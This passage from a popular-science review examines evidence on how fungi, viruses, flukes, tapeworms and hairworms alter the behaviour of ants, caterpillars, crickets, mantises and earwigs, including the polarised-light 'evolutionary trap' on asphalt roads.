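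This damage explains why a dead ant stays attached, but not why it bit in the first place. In the hours before the bite, infected ants were still using their jaws to clean their legs and antennae, which takes fine control. The bite was also strong enough to cut into the main vein of 27 of the 29 leaves Hughes and colleagues checked. Something must trigger the bite before the muscles fail, but nobody has established what. *E. muscae* reaches the brain, whereas *Ophiocordyceps* seems to work from outside it, presumably by secreting something that acts on the ant's nerves.

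Light may help to guide the ant. The midday bite suggests a response to the sun, although Hughes and colleagues point out that the cue could be temperature or humidity. *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target* (Dopp and de Bekker, 2025) reviews later evidence that ants infected with *Ophiocordyceps* attach themselves where the light under the canopy is at a particular level. When researchers changed the light in the field, the fungus grew its spore-bearing structure on fewer of the dead ants, and when they moved the dead ants elsewhere, the fungus stopped developing. These experiments show that the fungus benefits from the right light after the ant has died, but they are weaker evidence that it makes the living ant look for light.

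### Ants the fungus can kill but not manipulate

*Ophiocordyceps* infects some ant species but not close relatives in the same woods. De Bekker, Quevillon and colleagues (2014), in *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite*, tested the simplest explanation, that the fungus can't enter the other species' bodies, using a fungus from South Carolina. At one site they had found 264 dead ants of two carpenter ant species, *Camponotus castaneus* and *Camponotus americanus*, nearly all clamped to the underside of a twig. A third carpenter ant, *Camponotus pennsylvanicus*, lives in the same woods, but they never found an infected one in 1,750 hours of searching over four years.

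The researchers bypassed the ants' skin by injecting the fungus into 30 workers of each species. The fungus killed all three species at about the same rate, but only the two natural hosts died biting, between 14 and 22 days after the injection. *C. pennsylvanicus* never bit a twig. The fungus multiplied inside these ants but never grew out of their corpses, so it couldn't have spread from them.

Killing a host and steering it are evidently different abilities, and steering requires a closer match to the host. The experiment included only one unsuitable species, because a fourth species reacted badly to the injection itself, so the result may not apply to every related species. This fungus manipulated two species, so the match isn't always with a single host. Another study, *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, also describes the fungus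 as a generalist.

De Bekker and colleagues kept ant brains alive in dishes and grew the fungus beside them to see what the match might consist of. The fungus secreted a largely different mixture of chemicals beside each ant species' brain. Between 69% and 85% of the compounds that increased beside a brain did so with only one of the four species tested. The researchers infer that the fungus manipulates an ant by secreting the right set of compounds in response to its brain. That is possible, but the fungus also produced a distinctive mixture beside the brains of ants it can't manipulate, and nobody has shown that any of these compounds makes an ant bite.

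An ant of the right species is still of no use to the fungus if it dies too early. The fungus never emerged from ants that died within nine days of infection, and no ant bit before day 14.

### Caterpillars and a single viral gene

Baculoviruses are a family of insect viruses, many of which cause tree-top disease in caterpillars. Healthy gypsy moth caterpillars climb to feed at night and come down by day, which helps them avoid predators. Infected ones climb and stay up. After they die, viral enzymes liquefy their bodies, and virus particles fall onto the leaves below. Since these caterpillars already climb every night, the virus may mainly need to stop them from coming down, rather than create a new behaviour.

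The gene *egt* has received the most attention. It encodes an enzyme that inactivates ecdysone, the main hormone that makes insects moult. Caterpillars normally stop feeding to moult. According to *Baculoviruses*, infected caterpillars don't moult, and they grow larger than usual, which gives the virus more tissue to turn into copies of itself. A milligram of caterpillar can yield more than ten million of the protein-coated packages in which the virus spreads.

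Kelli Hoover and colleagues connected this gene to climbing in 2011, in *A gene for an extended phenotype*. *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae* reports that deleting *egt* from the gypsy moth's virus disrupted the climbing, and that putting the gene back restored it. This recovery makes it unlikely that the researchers had damaged another part of the virus when they removed the gene. Few other cases connect a specific parasite gene to a specific change in the host's behaviour so directly.

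The result is less general than the paper's title might suggest. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* summarises the later work. Deleting *egt* also made infected caterpillars of the beet armyworm, *Spodoptera exigua*, die lower down. Deleting it from two other baculoviruses, one of which infects silkworms, had no effect on the hosts' behaviour. One of those two viruses can also infect the beet armyworm, so the role of *egt* differs between viruses even within a single host species.

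Even where *egt* matters, it may not act on climbing directly. Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, found that the gene keeps infected beet armyworms alive for longer. Without it, the caterpillars died before they reached the stage at which the disease makes them climb, so something else must cause the climbing in these caterpillars. Caterpillars also often change their behaviour around a moult and may climb then anyway. Han and colleagues warn that if a caterpillar happens to die near a moult, a gene that merely blocks moulting could be mistaken for a gene for tree-top disease.

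A second viral gene, *ptp*, makes infected caterpillars of some species more active. In one virus, deleting it reduced how far the caterpillars spread out horizontally but not how high they climbed, so the two changes probably have separate causes. The gene encodes an enzyme, but Katsuma and colleagues (2012), in *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity*, found that the enzyme's chemical activity apparently doesn't cause the extra movement in silkworms. The protein is also part of the virus particle's structure, and without it the virus was much less active in several tissues, especially the brain. Both *ptp* and *egt* seem to have come from an ancient insect host, so the virus may be changing insects' behavior with genes that first evolved in insects.

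The virus may also make caterpillars climb by changing how they respond to light. Elya and colleagues cite evidence that infection causes such a change in the caterpillars of two moths, the gypsy moth and the cotton bollworm. Daylight comes mostly from above, so a caterpillar that moves towards light will generally climb. If this is how the virus works, it doesn't need to affect the caterpillar's sense of up and down, but it does depend on the light coming from above. Light from below should send the caterpillar down.

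### The daily clock as a shared target

The two fungi and the viruses evolved their effects independently, yet all three disturb the daily timing of their hosts' behaviour. Dopp and de Bekker propose that this is because all three act on the host's circadian clock. They argue that the clock influences many behaviours at once, so a parasite that can alter it can affect all of them. The clock is also open to interference because it has to respond to outside signals. Insects shift their daily activity in response to food, temperature and the company of other insects. Other parasites also manipulate their hosts on a schedule. Hairworms, for example, make infected crickets enter water at night.

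About halfway through an *Ophiocordyceps* infection, most of the genes in an ant's head that normally follow a daily rhythm lose that rhythm. Around the same stage, infected ants wander at all hours instead of foraging on a regular schedule. The central clock genes keep their rhythm, which suggests the clock still runs but no longer controls much of what it usually does. Dopp and de Bekker think the loss of daily rhythm helps the fungus at first by keeping infected ants away from nest-mates that would attack them, and that the surviving clock may later help time the climb and the bite.

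Any infection can disturb an animal's daily rhythm, so these changes might just be signs of illness. To check this, researchers compared the ants with others infected by *Beauveria*, a fungus that kills insects without manipulating them. The ants with *Beauveria* were still active in a daily pattern, though at different hours, and far fewer of their genes lost their rhythm. This makes illness alone a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the lost rhythms cause the wandering. The evidence from caterpillars is weaker still and consists mainly of changes in the activity of clock genes.

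Flies are the only hosts in which researchers have intervened in the clock and seen a change in the manipulated behaviour, and those results support a narrower version of the proposal. Disabling the cells that generate the fly's daily rhythm had no effect on the final burst of running. The DN1p cells, which adjust the fly's activity to its surroundings, did matter in at least some of the experiments. Dopp and de Bekker make the same distinction. On present evidence, *E. muscae* has its own timer and uses the part of the fly's clock system that turns signals into movement.

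## Two worms in ants: one switches behaviour on and off, one lengthens life

The fungi and viruses that make insects climb can kill them and still spread, because their spores or virus particles survive outside the body. Some parasitic worms can't do this, because they must be alive inside their host when the next host eats it. Two such worms affect ants very differently. The lancet fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, makes an ant bite onto a plant in cool conditions, and the ant usually goes back to normal when the day warms up. The tapeworm *Anomotaenia brevis* turns its ant into an idle worker that stays in the nest and lives for years.

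### A larva beside the jaw nerves

Adult lancet flukes live in the bile ducts of grazing mammals such as sheep, cattle and deer. Land snails eat the eggs in the mammals' droppings, and the larvae that develop in the snails come out in balls of slime, which ants eat. Inside the ant, the larvae bore through the wall of the crop, a pouch that stores food. Most settle in the abdomen and form cysts, but one, or occasionally two or three, moves to the head and lodges at the subesophageal ganglion, the same structure that the jewel wasp stings in cockroaches. The cycle starts again when a mammal swallows the ant along with the plant.

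Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues (2018), in *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*, used X-rays to scan the heads of ants they had found biting flowers. Every head had at least one unencysted larva at the front of the ganglion. In the two heads they scanned most closely, a larva's sucker touched the nerve tissue. The nerve cells that drive the fast jaw-closing muscles have branches in the same region. The five abdomens they scanned held between 6 and 98 cysts.

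The larva's position suggests how it could affect the jaws, but not why the ant bites in the evening and behaves normally the next day. Martín-Vega and colleagues suspect that the larva presses on the ganglion differently as the temperature changes, or that it temporarily interferes with the ganglion's chemistry. They couldn't test either idea with their scans, because all the infected ants had been biting when caught.

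The larvae apparently have to mature before any of this starts. Edison (2025), in *Altered behaviour and transmission ecology of fluke-infected zombie ants*, found 23 ants in Alberta, Canada, that contained only immature larvae, and none of these ants had been on a plant. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023), in *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, describe the larva in the head as an altruist that helps its relatives in the abdomen reach a mammal. The larvae all need the same next host, so they avoid one obvious source of conflict between parasites that share an animal.

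### Temperature as a switch

Gasque and Fredensborg counted 1,264 ants biting plants around four anthills in a Danish forest on 13 days. Temperature was the best predictor of how many were biting, and the odds of biting fell by about a tenth for each extra degree. The researchers also glued numbered tags to 172 ants. Tagged ants switched between biting and normal behaviour more often on days when the temperature varied more. Of 30 that were biting one September evening, 29 were still biting in the same place the next morning. When the weather turned cold in autumn, up to a third of the ants held on all day.

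According to Martín-Vega and colleagues, ants in Alberta that have bitten a flower overnight let go the next day if the air warms above 18–20°C. But when Edison watched two ant species there, 60–80% of the ants that used a plant came and went each day, and in one species about a fifth stayed attached whatever the weather. In that species, light predicted biting better than humidity or time of day. Edison had to leave temperature out of the comparison because it was too closely related to light and humidity. On hot afternoons, though, more ants were biting when the light was dim than when it was bright, so temperature is probably not the only cue.

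Experiments give stronger evidence that temperature matters. Gasque and Fredensborg cite an earlier laboratory study in which temperature affected biting but light and humidity did not. In *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics*, Li, Goater and Wasmuth (2026) got most infected ants to let go by moving them from a chamber at 10°C to one at 25°C. Many bit again when moved back. Nobody knows whether temperature acts on the larva, the ant, or both.

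Letting go helps the fluke because the larvae die if the ant dies. A mammal is unlikely to eat a particular ant on the ant's first evening on a plant, so the fluke does better if the ant survives to bite again. An ant that stayed on an exposed plant through a hot day could overheat or dry out. Deer also tend to graze during cool hours. Infected ants seem to survive the winter too, since Gasque and Fredensborg saw up to five times as many biting in April as in other months.

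Temperature is therefore a proxy for both the danger to the ant and the chance that a grazing animal is nearby. The biting responds to temperature much as a street lamp responds to dusk, whether or not anyone is walking past. There is no evidence that the fluke detects approaching mammals, so the biting is open-loop with respect to whether a grazing animal eats the ant.

The fluke is a recent arrival in Alberta, where it manipulates ant species that don't live in Europe, so it evidently doesn't need a long shared history with each species. But the Canadian ants belong to the same genus as its European hosts, *Formica*, so the parts of the nervous system that it affects may be much the same. The *Ophiocordyceps* fungus from South Carolina, by contrast, could kill a carpenter ant from its own woods but couldn't make it bite.

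### Chemistry in the biting ant's brain

Li and colleagues looked for chemical differences between the brains of infected and uninfected ants at four stages of the behaviour. At 10°C, they sampled infected ants that had climbed a plant and were opening and closing their jaws, and others that were biting. At 25°C, they sampled infected ants within seconds of letting go, and others at least 40 minutes later. Uninfected ants spent the same time at the same temperatures. A single ant brain contains very little of these chemicals, so each sample pooled six brains. Each stage had six samples from infected ants and six from uninfected ants.

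The largest difference was in adenosine, a chemical that dampens nerve activity and helps regulate sleep in insects. While infected ants were biting, their brains contained 2.9 times as much of it as those of uninfected ants. Serotonin was 22% lower in infected ants, but only at 25°C, after they had let go. Dopamine didn't differ at any stage.

The result for tyramine, a relative of octopamine linked to movement in ants, is less secure. Li and colleagues report that tyramine was 16% lower in infected ants, again only after release. But with all samples included, it was 12% lower in infected ants overall. The difference depended on temperature only when the researchers left out two samples with unusually high readings.

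Lower serotonin and tyramine might explain why ants often linger on the plant after letting go, since both chemicals are linked to more activity in other ants. The adenosine result fits the idea that the fluke uses the ant's ability to sleep. Some wasps and bees, which are related to ants, spend the night motionless on plants, often on flowers. If ants have kept some of that behaviour, the fluke might only need to trigger it at the right time.

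These comparisons rule out temperature as the whole explanation, because the uninfected ants were just as cold, but they can't show that adenosine makes an ant bite. The infected ants were biting, motionless and not feeding, while the uninfected ants weren't biting, so the extra adenosine could be a result of the behaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of the chemicals could come from the larva, which was inside the brains they analysed. Their wider survey measured 85 small molecules, so a few differences are more likely to have arisen by chance. An average over six whole brains could also hide a change confined to the tissue around the larva, so the normal dopamine reading doesn't rule out a role for dopamine.

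The paper's conclusion that the fluke uses "separate and targeted neurochemical mechanisms" is therefore stronger than its evidence. A better test would give uninfected ants adenosine to see whether they bite, or block adenosine receptors in infected ants to see whether they stop biting. Researchers have done that kind of experiment with dopamine and the jewel wasp's venom, but not yet with the fluke.

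### Why 39 out of 70 is not a success rate

To collect biting ants, Li and colleagues placed 70 infected ants in cold chambers, and 39 of them (56%) bit a plant and went into the analysis. So infection and cold together don't guarantee a bite in the time allowed.

The true rate could be higher or lower. The researchers had already seen these ants biting, which tends to raise the measured rate. They then warmed the ants to make them let go and discarded any that held on for more than three hours, which may have removed the most strongly affected ones. Moving the ants between chambers could also have disturbed them. On the first day 38 of 57 ants bit, but two days later only 1 of 13 did. By then the researchers already had the 36 brains they needed for that stage, so they may not have waited as long for ants to bite.

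If an ant fails to bite one evening, the fluke probably loses little, because it may get another chance the next day. A fungus that kills its ant, however, gets only one bite from it.

### Ants that outlive their sisters

The tapeworm *Anomotaenia brevis* infects *Temnothorax nylanderi*, an ant two or three millimetres long that nests in acorns and hollow sticks on the forest floor. Adult tapeworms live in woodpeckers, and ants pick up the eggs from the birds' droppings and feed them to their own larvae. The young tapeworms live in the ant's abdomen, sometimes dozens in one ant, and never enter its brain. They stay there until a woodpecker breaks open the nest and eats the ants. Infected workers are yellow instead of brown, do little work and stay near the brood. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Parasitic tapeworm influences the behavior and lifespan of uninfected members* reports that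 they are also less inclined to flee from a simulated woodpecker attack.

Beros, Lenhart and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme lifespan extension in tapeworm-infected ant workers*, followed marked ants in 57 laboratory colonies for three years. At the end, 52 of the 98 infected workers were still alive, but none of the 285 marked uninfected workers from the same colonies were. The infected workers survived about as well as queens, which can live for up to 20 years. The real difference in lifespan between infected and uninfected workers is probably larger, because the infected workers were at least a year old when the study began, whereas half of the uninfected workers had just emerged as adults.

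The laboratory colonies had regular food and no predators, so avoiding the dangers of foraging can't be the main reason infected workers lived longer there. Another possible reason is that their nestmates look after them unusually well. When Beros and colleagues recorded which ants were being groomed, fed, carried or touched with antennae, infected workers received more attention than other workers and more than the queen.

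The infected ants apparently attracted this attention by their smell, and did not get it by begging. The researchers coated glass beads with the waxy chemicals from the ants' skin and put the beads in nests. Uninfected ants touched beads that smelled of infected nestmates more often than beads that smelled of uninfected ones. The tapeworm therefore also affects ants that don't carry it. But nobody has shown that the extra care is what lengthens the infected ants' lives.

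The ant's long life probably helps the tapeworm because years may pass before a woodpecker opens a particular acorn. This benefit is inferred from the tapeworm's life cycle, so the evidence is weaker than in the killifish case, where birds in a field experiment ate far more of the infected fish. A parallel in another social insect makes the benefit more plausible. *A Strepsipteran parasite extends the lifespan of workers in a social wasp* (Beani, Dallai and colleagues, 2021) reports that two-thirds of the paper wasp workers infected with a female of the insect *Xenos vesparum* survived the winter, as future queens do. Workers normally live only a few weeks.

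### Looking for imitated signals

Ant queens and workers often develop from the same genes, so a worker already has the genes for a queen's long life. In *Cestode infection is linked to transcriptional shifts in neuropeptide signalling*, Blasi, Schwolow and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tapeworm makes workers use these genes. They measured gene activity in the brain and fat body of queens, infected workers and uninfected workers. The fat body is an organ that stores energy and helps control metabolism and immunity.

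In the fat body, the gene activity of infected workers fell between that of queens and uninfected workers. Infected workers shared 111 of their more active genes with queens, while uninfected workers shared only 37. Some of these genes affect ageing and resistance to stress. But the two groups of workers shared 318 such genes with each other, so the infected ants were only partly queen-like. In an earlier study of whole abdomens, *Parasite Presence Induces Gene Expression Changes in an Ant Host*, Stoldt, Klein and colleagues (2021) found just six genes that were more active in both infected workers and queens. They concluded that queen-specific genes did not explain the long lives.

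The brain looked much less like a queen's. The genes for many neuropeptides, small proteins that nerve cells use as signals, were less active in infected workers than in either queens or uninfected workers. One of these signals promotes aggression and movement in insects, and another promotes feeding. Lower levels of these signals could explain why infected ants are idle, so the tapeworm may lengthen life and reduce activity in separate ways.

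A parasite could produce such changes by copying its host's signals. Blasi and colleagues found genes for six families of neuropeptides in the tapeworm, but none closely matched the ant's. Neither did any of the proteins that the tapeworm was already known to release into the ant's blood. This counts against the simplest form of imitation, but a molecule can act on a receptor without closely resembling the usual signal, and the tapeworm might use something other than a protein. It does release a good deal of material. *Parasite prevalence in a social host has colony-wide impacts on transcriptional activity* (Sistermans, Darras and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 7% of the proteins in an infected ant's blood come from the tapeworm.

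Blasi and colleagues favour an indirect explanation, in which the infection shifts the ant's own systems for controlling metabolism and ageing. That is plausible, but gene activity alone can't establish it. Infected workers are likely to be older than the uninfected ants in the comparison, and age also changes which genes are active. The ants also become infected as larvae, so the tapeworm may act partly by altering how they develop. In that case, some of the effects might remain even if the tapeworm stopped releasing anything into the adult ant.

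### Who bears the cost

A controlled host can look healthy. In the 2021 study, the infected workers were about as heavy as young nurses, used energy at the same rate and lived far longer. Infection harms the ant mainly when a woodpecker opens the nest.

Beros and colleagues found that uninfected foragers in colonies with infected workers died at about 1.4 times the rate of foragers in colonies without them. The uninfected ants' weight, fat and energy use showed no sign of strain, although the obvious explanation for the extra deaths is the work of feeding and caring for the idle infected ants.

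Sistermans and colleagues reanalysed these survival records and found that uninfected workers, infected workers and queens all survived less well in colonies where a larger share of the workers was infected. Ants in larger colonies survived better. The researchers hadn't assigned the infections, so poor survival could be partly a cause of the higher infected share. If a colony is doing badly and its uninfected workers die, the infected share rises even if no more ants catch the tapeworm.

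The ants' evolution depends mostly on how many new queens and males the colony produces, since workers rarely reproduce. Beros and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork in which infected colonies produced about as many offspring as uninfected ones, though with a higher proportion of males. If the colony loses so little, ants would gain little by throwing out their infected sisters, which may be one reason they keep feeding them.

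## Hairworms that send insects into water, and onto asphalt

A hairworm has to leave its host, unlike the tapeworm, which has to stay in an ant's abdomen until a woodpecker eats the ant. The hairworm grows up inside a land insect, but it can breed only in water and would dry out if it emerged somewhere dry.

Hairworms make up the phylum Nematomorpha. In most species, the adults mate in fresh water and the females lay long strings of eggs. The larvae gather on the bottom, where the young of mayflies and other aquatic insects eat them. A larva eaten by a young mayfly forms a cyst inside it and stays there while the mayfly grows wings and leaves the water. If a cricket or mantis eats the mayfly, the larva comes out of its cyst and grows by absorbing nutrients from its new host. When the worm is mature, the insect enters water and the worm emerges. Kirangwa, Bednarski and colleagues (2026) explain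 in *Comparative genomics of parasitoid lifestyle as exemplified by Mermithidae and Nematomorpha* that the adult worm never feeds, so it has to breed on the reserves it built up inside the insect.

Hairworms are unusually simple animals by one rough measure. *Rampant loss of universal metazoan genes revealed by a chromosome-level genome assembly* describes two hairworm genomes, with about 11,100 and 8,700 genes. They lack around 30% of the genes that almost all other animals share.

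*Genomic insights into kin selection and developmental conflict in co-occurring hairworm parasites* (Dowle, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) accepts that hairworms can make insects enter water, but says that the literature has sometimes exaggerated how extreme the manipulation is. Some species don't seem to make their hosts jump into water at all.

### Wandering, thirst or light

Biologists have proposed three explanations for how the insect ends up in water. The worm might make the insect wander erratically until it comes across water, and then make it go in. The worm might make the insect thirsty. Or it might make the insect move towards the polarised light that water reflects, much as some infected caterpillars may climb because they move towards light.

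The thirst explanation dates back to at least 1922, but nobody had tested it experimentally until Coates, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) compared infected house crickets with thirsty ones in *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms*. The infected crickets had eaten snails containing larvae of the hairworm *Paragordius varius* 26 days before the test. The thirsty crickets had gone without water for two days. Each cricket had up to ten minutes in a Y-shaped maze with metre-long arms. Two arms ended in a trough, and only one trough held water.

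Neither the infected crickets nor the thirsty ones chose the arm with water more often than expected by chance. Thirsty crickets should look for water, so probably none of the crickets could detect it from a metre away in this maze. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that hairworms make crickets seek water.

The crickets' behaviour at the edge of the trough is more informative. Infected and thirsty crickets were both more likely than their controls to interact with the water, though the difference for infected crickets was only just statistically significant. Thirsty crickets held their heads underwater, often for more than five seconds, but were no more likely than controls to get in. Every infected cricket that interacted with the water got in completely. An ordinary cricket has good reason to stay out, since it could drown or be eaten by a predator. Infection,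 unlike thirst, seems to remove the reluctance to get in.

Coates and colleagues also compared proteins in the crickets' blood. Infection changed the levels of 27 proteins and dehydration changed 17, with no overlap. This is weaker evidence against thirst than it seems, because the researchers detected 388 proteins in the dehydration experiment but only 134 in the infection experiment, so they couldn't have seen most of the possible overlap. A worm could also act on the brain circuits that produce thirst without drying out the cricket, and blood proteins might not show that. The difference in behaviour is stronger evidence against thirst, at least for this worm and this cricket.

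The results fit the second step of the wandering explanation, in which the insect reaches water and enters it. They don't show whether infected crickets also wander more. The maze didn't test the effect of polarised light, so the results aren't evidence against it. Coates and colleagues suggest that polarised light may matter more to mantises, which live in trees above the water, than to crickets on the ground.

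The worm and the cricket in this experiment may not share a history in nature. *P. varius* lives in the Americas, where house crickets arrived in the 18th century at the earliest, and nobody knows whether it infects them in the wild. But its known hosts include other crickets, so it may be acting on a nervous system much like those it evolved with, as the lancet fluke seems to do in Canadian ants.

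### How polarised light leads a mantis to water

Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. In direct sunlight they vibrate in every such direction, but a smooth horizontal surface mostly reflects the waves that vibrate horizontally. Many insects can distinguish this horizontally polarised light from ordinary light. The degree of polarisation runs from 0%, for direct sunlight, to 100%, when all the waves vibrate in the same plane. Deep, dark water reflects strongly polarised light. The light from shallow water over a pale bottom is only weakly polarised, because unpolarised light from the bottom mixes with the reflection.

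A Japanese group had earlier found that mantises infected with the hairworm *Chordodes formosanus* move towards horizontally polarised light. In *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024) asked whether this preference leads the mantises to water where the worm's larvae can survive. The larvae have to stay wet until an aquatic insect eats them and carries them onto land, so a puddle that dries up is useless to them.

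The researchers measured the light reflected from 30 bodies of water in places where hairworms live. The light's average degree of polarisation was 38% for water that lasts all year and 13% for water that dries up. Brightness didn't distinguish the two. At 23% polarisation, a body of water was equally likely to be permanent or temporary, and above that it was more likely to be permanent.

In a choice test with horizontally polarised light, infected mantises were more likely to go towards the light the more strongly polarised it was. In a greenhouse 20 metres long, with four pools that reflected light with average polarisations of 2%, 23%, 43% and 61%, infected mantises entered the strongly polarising pools more often than the 2% pool. So the worm's effect on the mantis both gets it to water and favours water that is likely to last, without either animal needing to tell how long a pond will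 last.

### The asphalt trap

Asphalt is also smooth and dark. On roads near the worms' habitat, Sawada and colleagues measured an average light polarisation of 30%, with readings from 16% to 57%. That average is above 23%, the level at which water is more likely than not to be permanent.

The researchers collected mantises from roads and trees at one site in Taiwan and one in Japan. More than 80% of the mantises on roads carried hairworms, compared with fewer than 20% of those in trees. The ratio of infected to uninfected mantises was therefore at least 4 to 1 on roads and at most 1 to 4 in trees, so the odds of being on a road instead of in a tree were at least 16 times as high for an infected mantis as for an uninfected one. At two other sites in Japan, more than 92% of mantises on roads were infected, but the researchers had none from trees for comparison.

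Infected mantises might turn up on roads more often simply because they wander more, so these counts don't show that asphalt attracts them. To test this, Sawada and colleagues built four short stretches of road in the greenhouse, one of asphalt and three of cement in different colours. The asphalt polarised light by 31%, and the cement by between 3% and 19%. Infected mantises walked on the asphalt more often than on any of the cement roads. Other differences between asphalt and cement, such as texture and perhaps warmth, could have contributed, but the tests with lights and pools make polarisation the most likely reason.

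A mantis that reaches a road becomes exhausted there or gets run over, and the worm dies with it. The researchers found more than 100 dead worms on about 500 metres of road in Osaka in 2021, and again in 2022.

Selection favoured hairworms whose hosts approached strongly polarised light, without requiring any response to water itself. This led hosts to water when water was the only common surface that polarised light in this way, but asphalt roads do so too, and the same response can lead a host onto a road. A mantis presumably corrects its course as it walks towards the reflection, so the steering may well be closed-loop with respect to light. But there is no evidence that the worm detects whether the mantis is approaching water or asphalt. The jewel wasp makes a similar mistake when it stings a piece of firm jelly in place of a brain, although in that case an experimenter had to put the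 jelly there.

Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. Sawada and colleagues believe it is the first known case of such a trap affecting a parasite through its host's senses. It is also an example of distribution shift, a change in circumstances that makes a cue or learned rule unreliable, which is a familiar problem in supervising AI models.

Natural selection could eventually correct the error, but slowly. A generation of *Chordodes* takes about a year, and selection can act only if worms already vary in how they affect their hosts. Making hosts prefer more strongly polarised light wouldn't be enough, because some asphalt polarises light more strongly than most permanent water. The worm would need to use some other difference between roads and ponds. Sawada and colleagues don't know whether deaths on roads are reducing worm numbers, and they call the trap "potential" in their title.

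### Did hairworms take genes from mantises?

Hairworms may owe some of their influence over mantises to genes that came from mantises. Tappei Mishina, a biologist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and colleagues made this claim in 2023 after measuring gene activity in the whole bodies of *Chordodes* worms and in the brains of their mantis hosts before, during and after the manipulation. According to RIKEN's *Stolen genes allow parasitic control of behavior* (2023), more than 3,000 of the worm's genes were more active during the manipulation and 1,500 were less active. Gene activity in the mantises' brains didn't change, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from gene activity in the brains of uninfected mantises.

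The researchers concluded that the worm makes its own proteins to act on the mantis's nervous system. That is plausible, because nerve cells can respond to a chemical signal without switching genes on or off. But a measurement of the whole brain could miss a change in a small group of cells, and nobody has yet shown that a particular worm protein makes a mantis approach light.

More surprisingly, over 1,400 of the worm's genes closely resembled mantis genes. Hairworms that don't infect mantises either lacked these genes or had very different versions. Some of the genes have roles in attraction to light, daily rhythms and the chemical signals that adjust nerve circuits. Mishina and colleagues proposed that the worm acquired the genes from mantises through horizontal gene transfer, in which genes pass between organisms other than by reproduction. This is common in bacteria but rare between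 animals. If *Chordodes* has about as many genes as the larger of the two hairworm genomes mentioned earlier, roughly one in eight of its genes would have come from mantises.

Other biologists questioned the claim when it appeared. In Scientific American's *How a Parasitic Worm Forces Praying Mantises to Drown Themselves*, Etienne Danchin of the Sophia Agrobiotech Institute in France pointed out that the researchers had found the sequences in samples of worm tissue but hadn't located them in the worm's genome. Some could therefore be contamination from the mantis. Julie Dunning Hotopp, a microbiologist at the University of Maryland, also wanted to wait for a whole genome before judging how much transfer had occurred. A news story in Science (2023) also raised the possibility that genes had moved from worm to mantis.

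Many of the mantis-like genes were more active in worms during the manipulation. Contamination alone doesn't easily explain this, because the worm is inside the mantis both before and during the manipulation. But the amount of mantis tissue that sticks to a worm might change as the worm matures, so the pattern doesn't rule out contamination.

De Vivo (2026), in *Open Data and Bioinformatics Reveal Species Misidentification in Chordodes (Phylum Nematomorpha)*, found another problem with the data after using a standard identifying gene to check the study's 19 worms. The researchers had labelled them all *Chordodes fukuii*, but eight matched *C. formosanus* and eleven matched *C. japonensis*, so the study had treated two species as one. De Vivo argues that this doesn't change the original results, because the worms' gene activity still grouped them by stage of infection. The error also shows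 how little reference material exists for these worms. De Vivo calls for a *Chordodes* genome, which would allow the test that Danchin and Dunning Hotopp asked for.

Kirangwa and colleagues compared whole genomes, including those of four other hairworms, and found nothing they could connect to host manipulation. They didn't include *Chordodes* or look for transferred genes, so their result neither supports nor refutes Mishina's. The gene transfer remains a serious but unconfirmed possibility. If real, it would help explain how a worm with few genes can produce signals that fit a mantis's nervous system. Some baculoviruses seem to affect caterpillars in a similar way, with genes that came from an ancient insect.

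### A nematode that sends earwigs into water

Mermithids are a family of nematodes, or roundworms, that also grow inside land arthropods and have to leave them in water or on very wet ground. Kirangwa and colleagues estimate that the nematode and hairworm lineages diverged about 550 million years ago, and biologists think that each group evolved its effect on hosts separately. This supports the idea that the behaviour is an adaptation, since independent origins are one of the signs of adaptation that Poulin proposed.

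In *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects*, Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues (2026) studied European earwigs from a botanic garden in New Zealand and the mermithid nematode that infects them, *Mermis nigrescens*. They measured gene activity in the earwigs' heads and in whole nematodes. Some earwigs were uninfected, some had a nematode less than 2 mm long, and some had one 7 to 9 mm long. To sample the animals during the manipulation itself, the researchers watched earwigs beside a small pool in the dark and froze each earwig and its worm when they saw the worm coming out in the water.

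Only six genes differed in activity between earwigs with small nematodes and those with larger ones, but 233 differed between earwigs with larger nematodes and those in the water. The researchers think the nematode has little effect on the earwig's nervous system until the worm is ready to leave. The delay makes sense, because an earwig that entered water too early would expose an immature nematode to conditions it might not survive.

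The contrast with the mantises, whose brains showed no change, may matter less than it seems, because Bhattarai and colleagues used whole heads, not just brains. They also froze the earwigs while the worm was emerging, so some of the 233 differences could be responses to injury or to being in water.

Three of the earwig genes that became more active during the manipulation help cells receive or pass on signals. One of them, *pde10a*, is involved in the response to dopamine, and mice without normal activity of this gene move less. Infected earwigs walk more before they enter water, which could help them find it. In the nematodes, genes involved in moving molecules across cell membranes became more active, as might happen if the worms were releasing something into the earwig.

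These are leads for further experiments, not an explanation. Each stage had only three or four samples. The groups of genes for signalling in the earwig and for transport in the nematode stood out only after the researchers stopped correcting for the many comparisons they had made, and omitting that correction makes chance findings much more likely. The nematode may also have been preparing for adult life outside the earwig. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest infecting earwigs experimentally to control when each infection begins.

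Thirst may still explain how another mermithid gets its host to water. Bhattarai and colleagues cite a 2004 study of a New Zealand sandhopper, a small beach crustacean. Infection made its blood more concentrated, as dehydration would, and infected sandhoppers burrowed down to wetter sand. So worms may differ in how they get their hosts to water.

### When the worm leaves

Once in the water, the worm no longer needs the insect. Unlike the larva of a jewel wasp, a hairworm doesn't have to kill its host to complete its development, and some hosts survive its exit in the laboratory. Survival is probably rare in the wild. Dowle and colleagues note that other animals may eat the insect after it enters the water.

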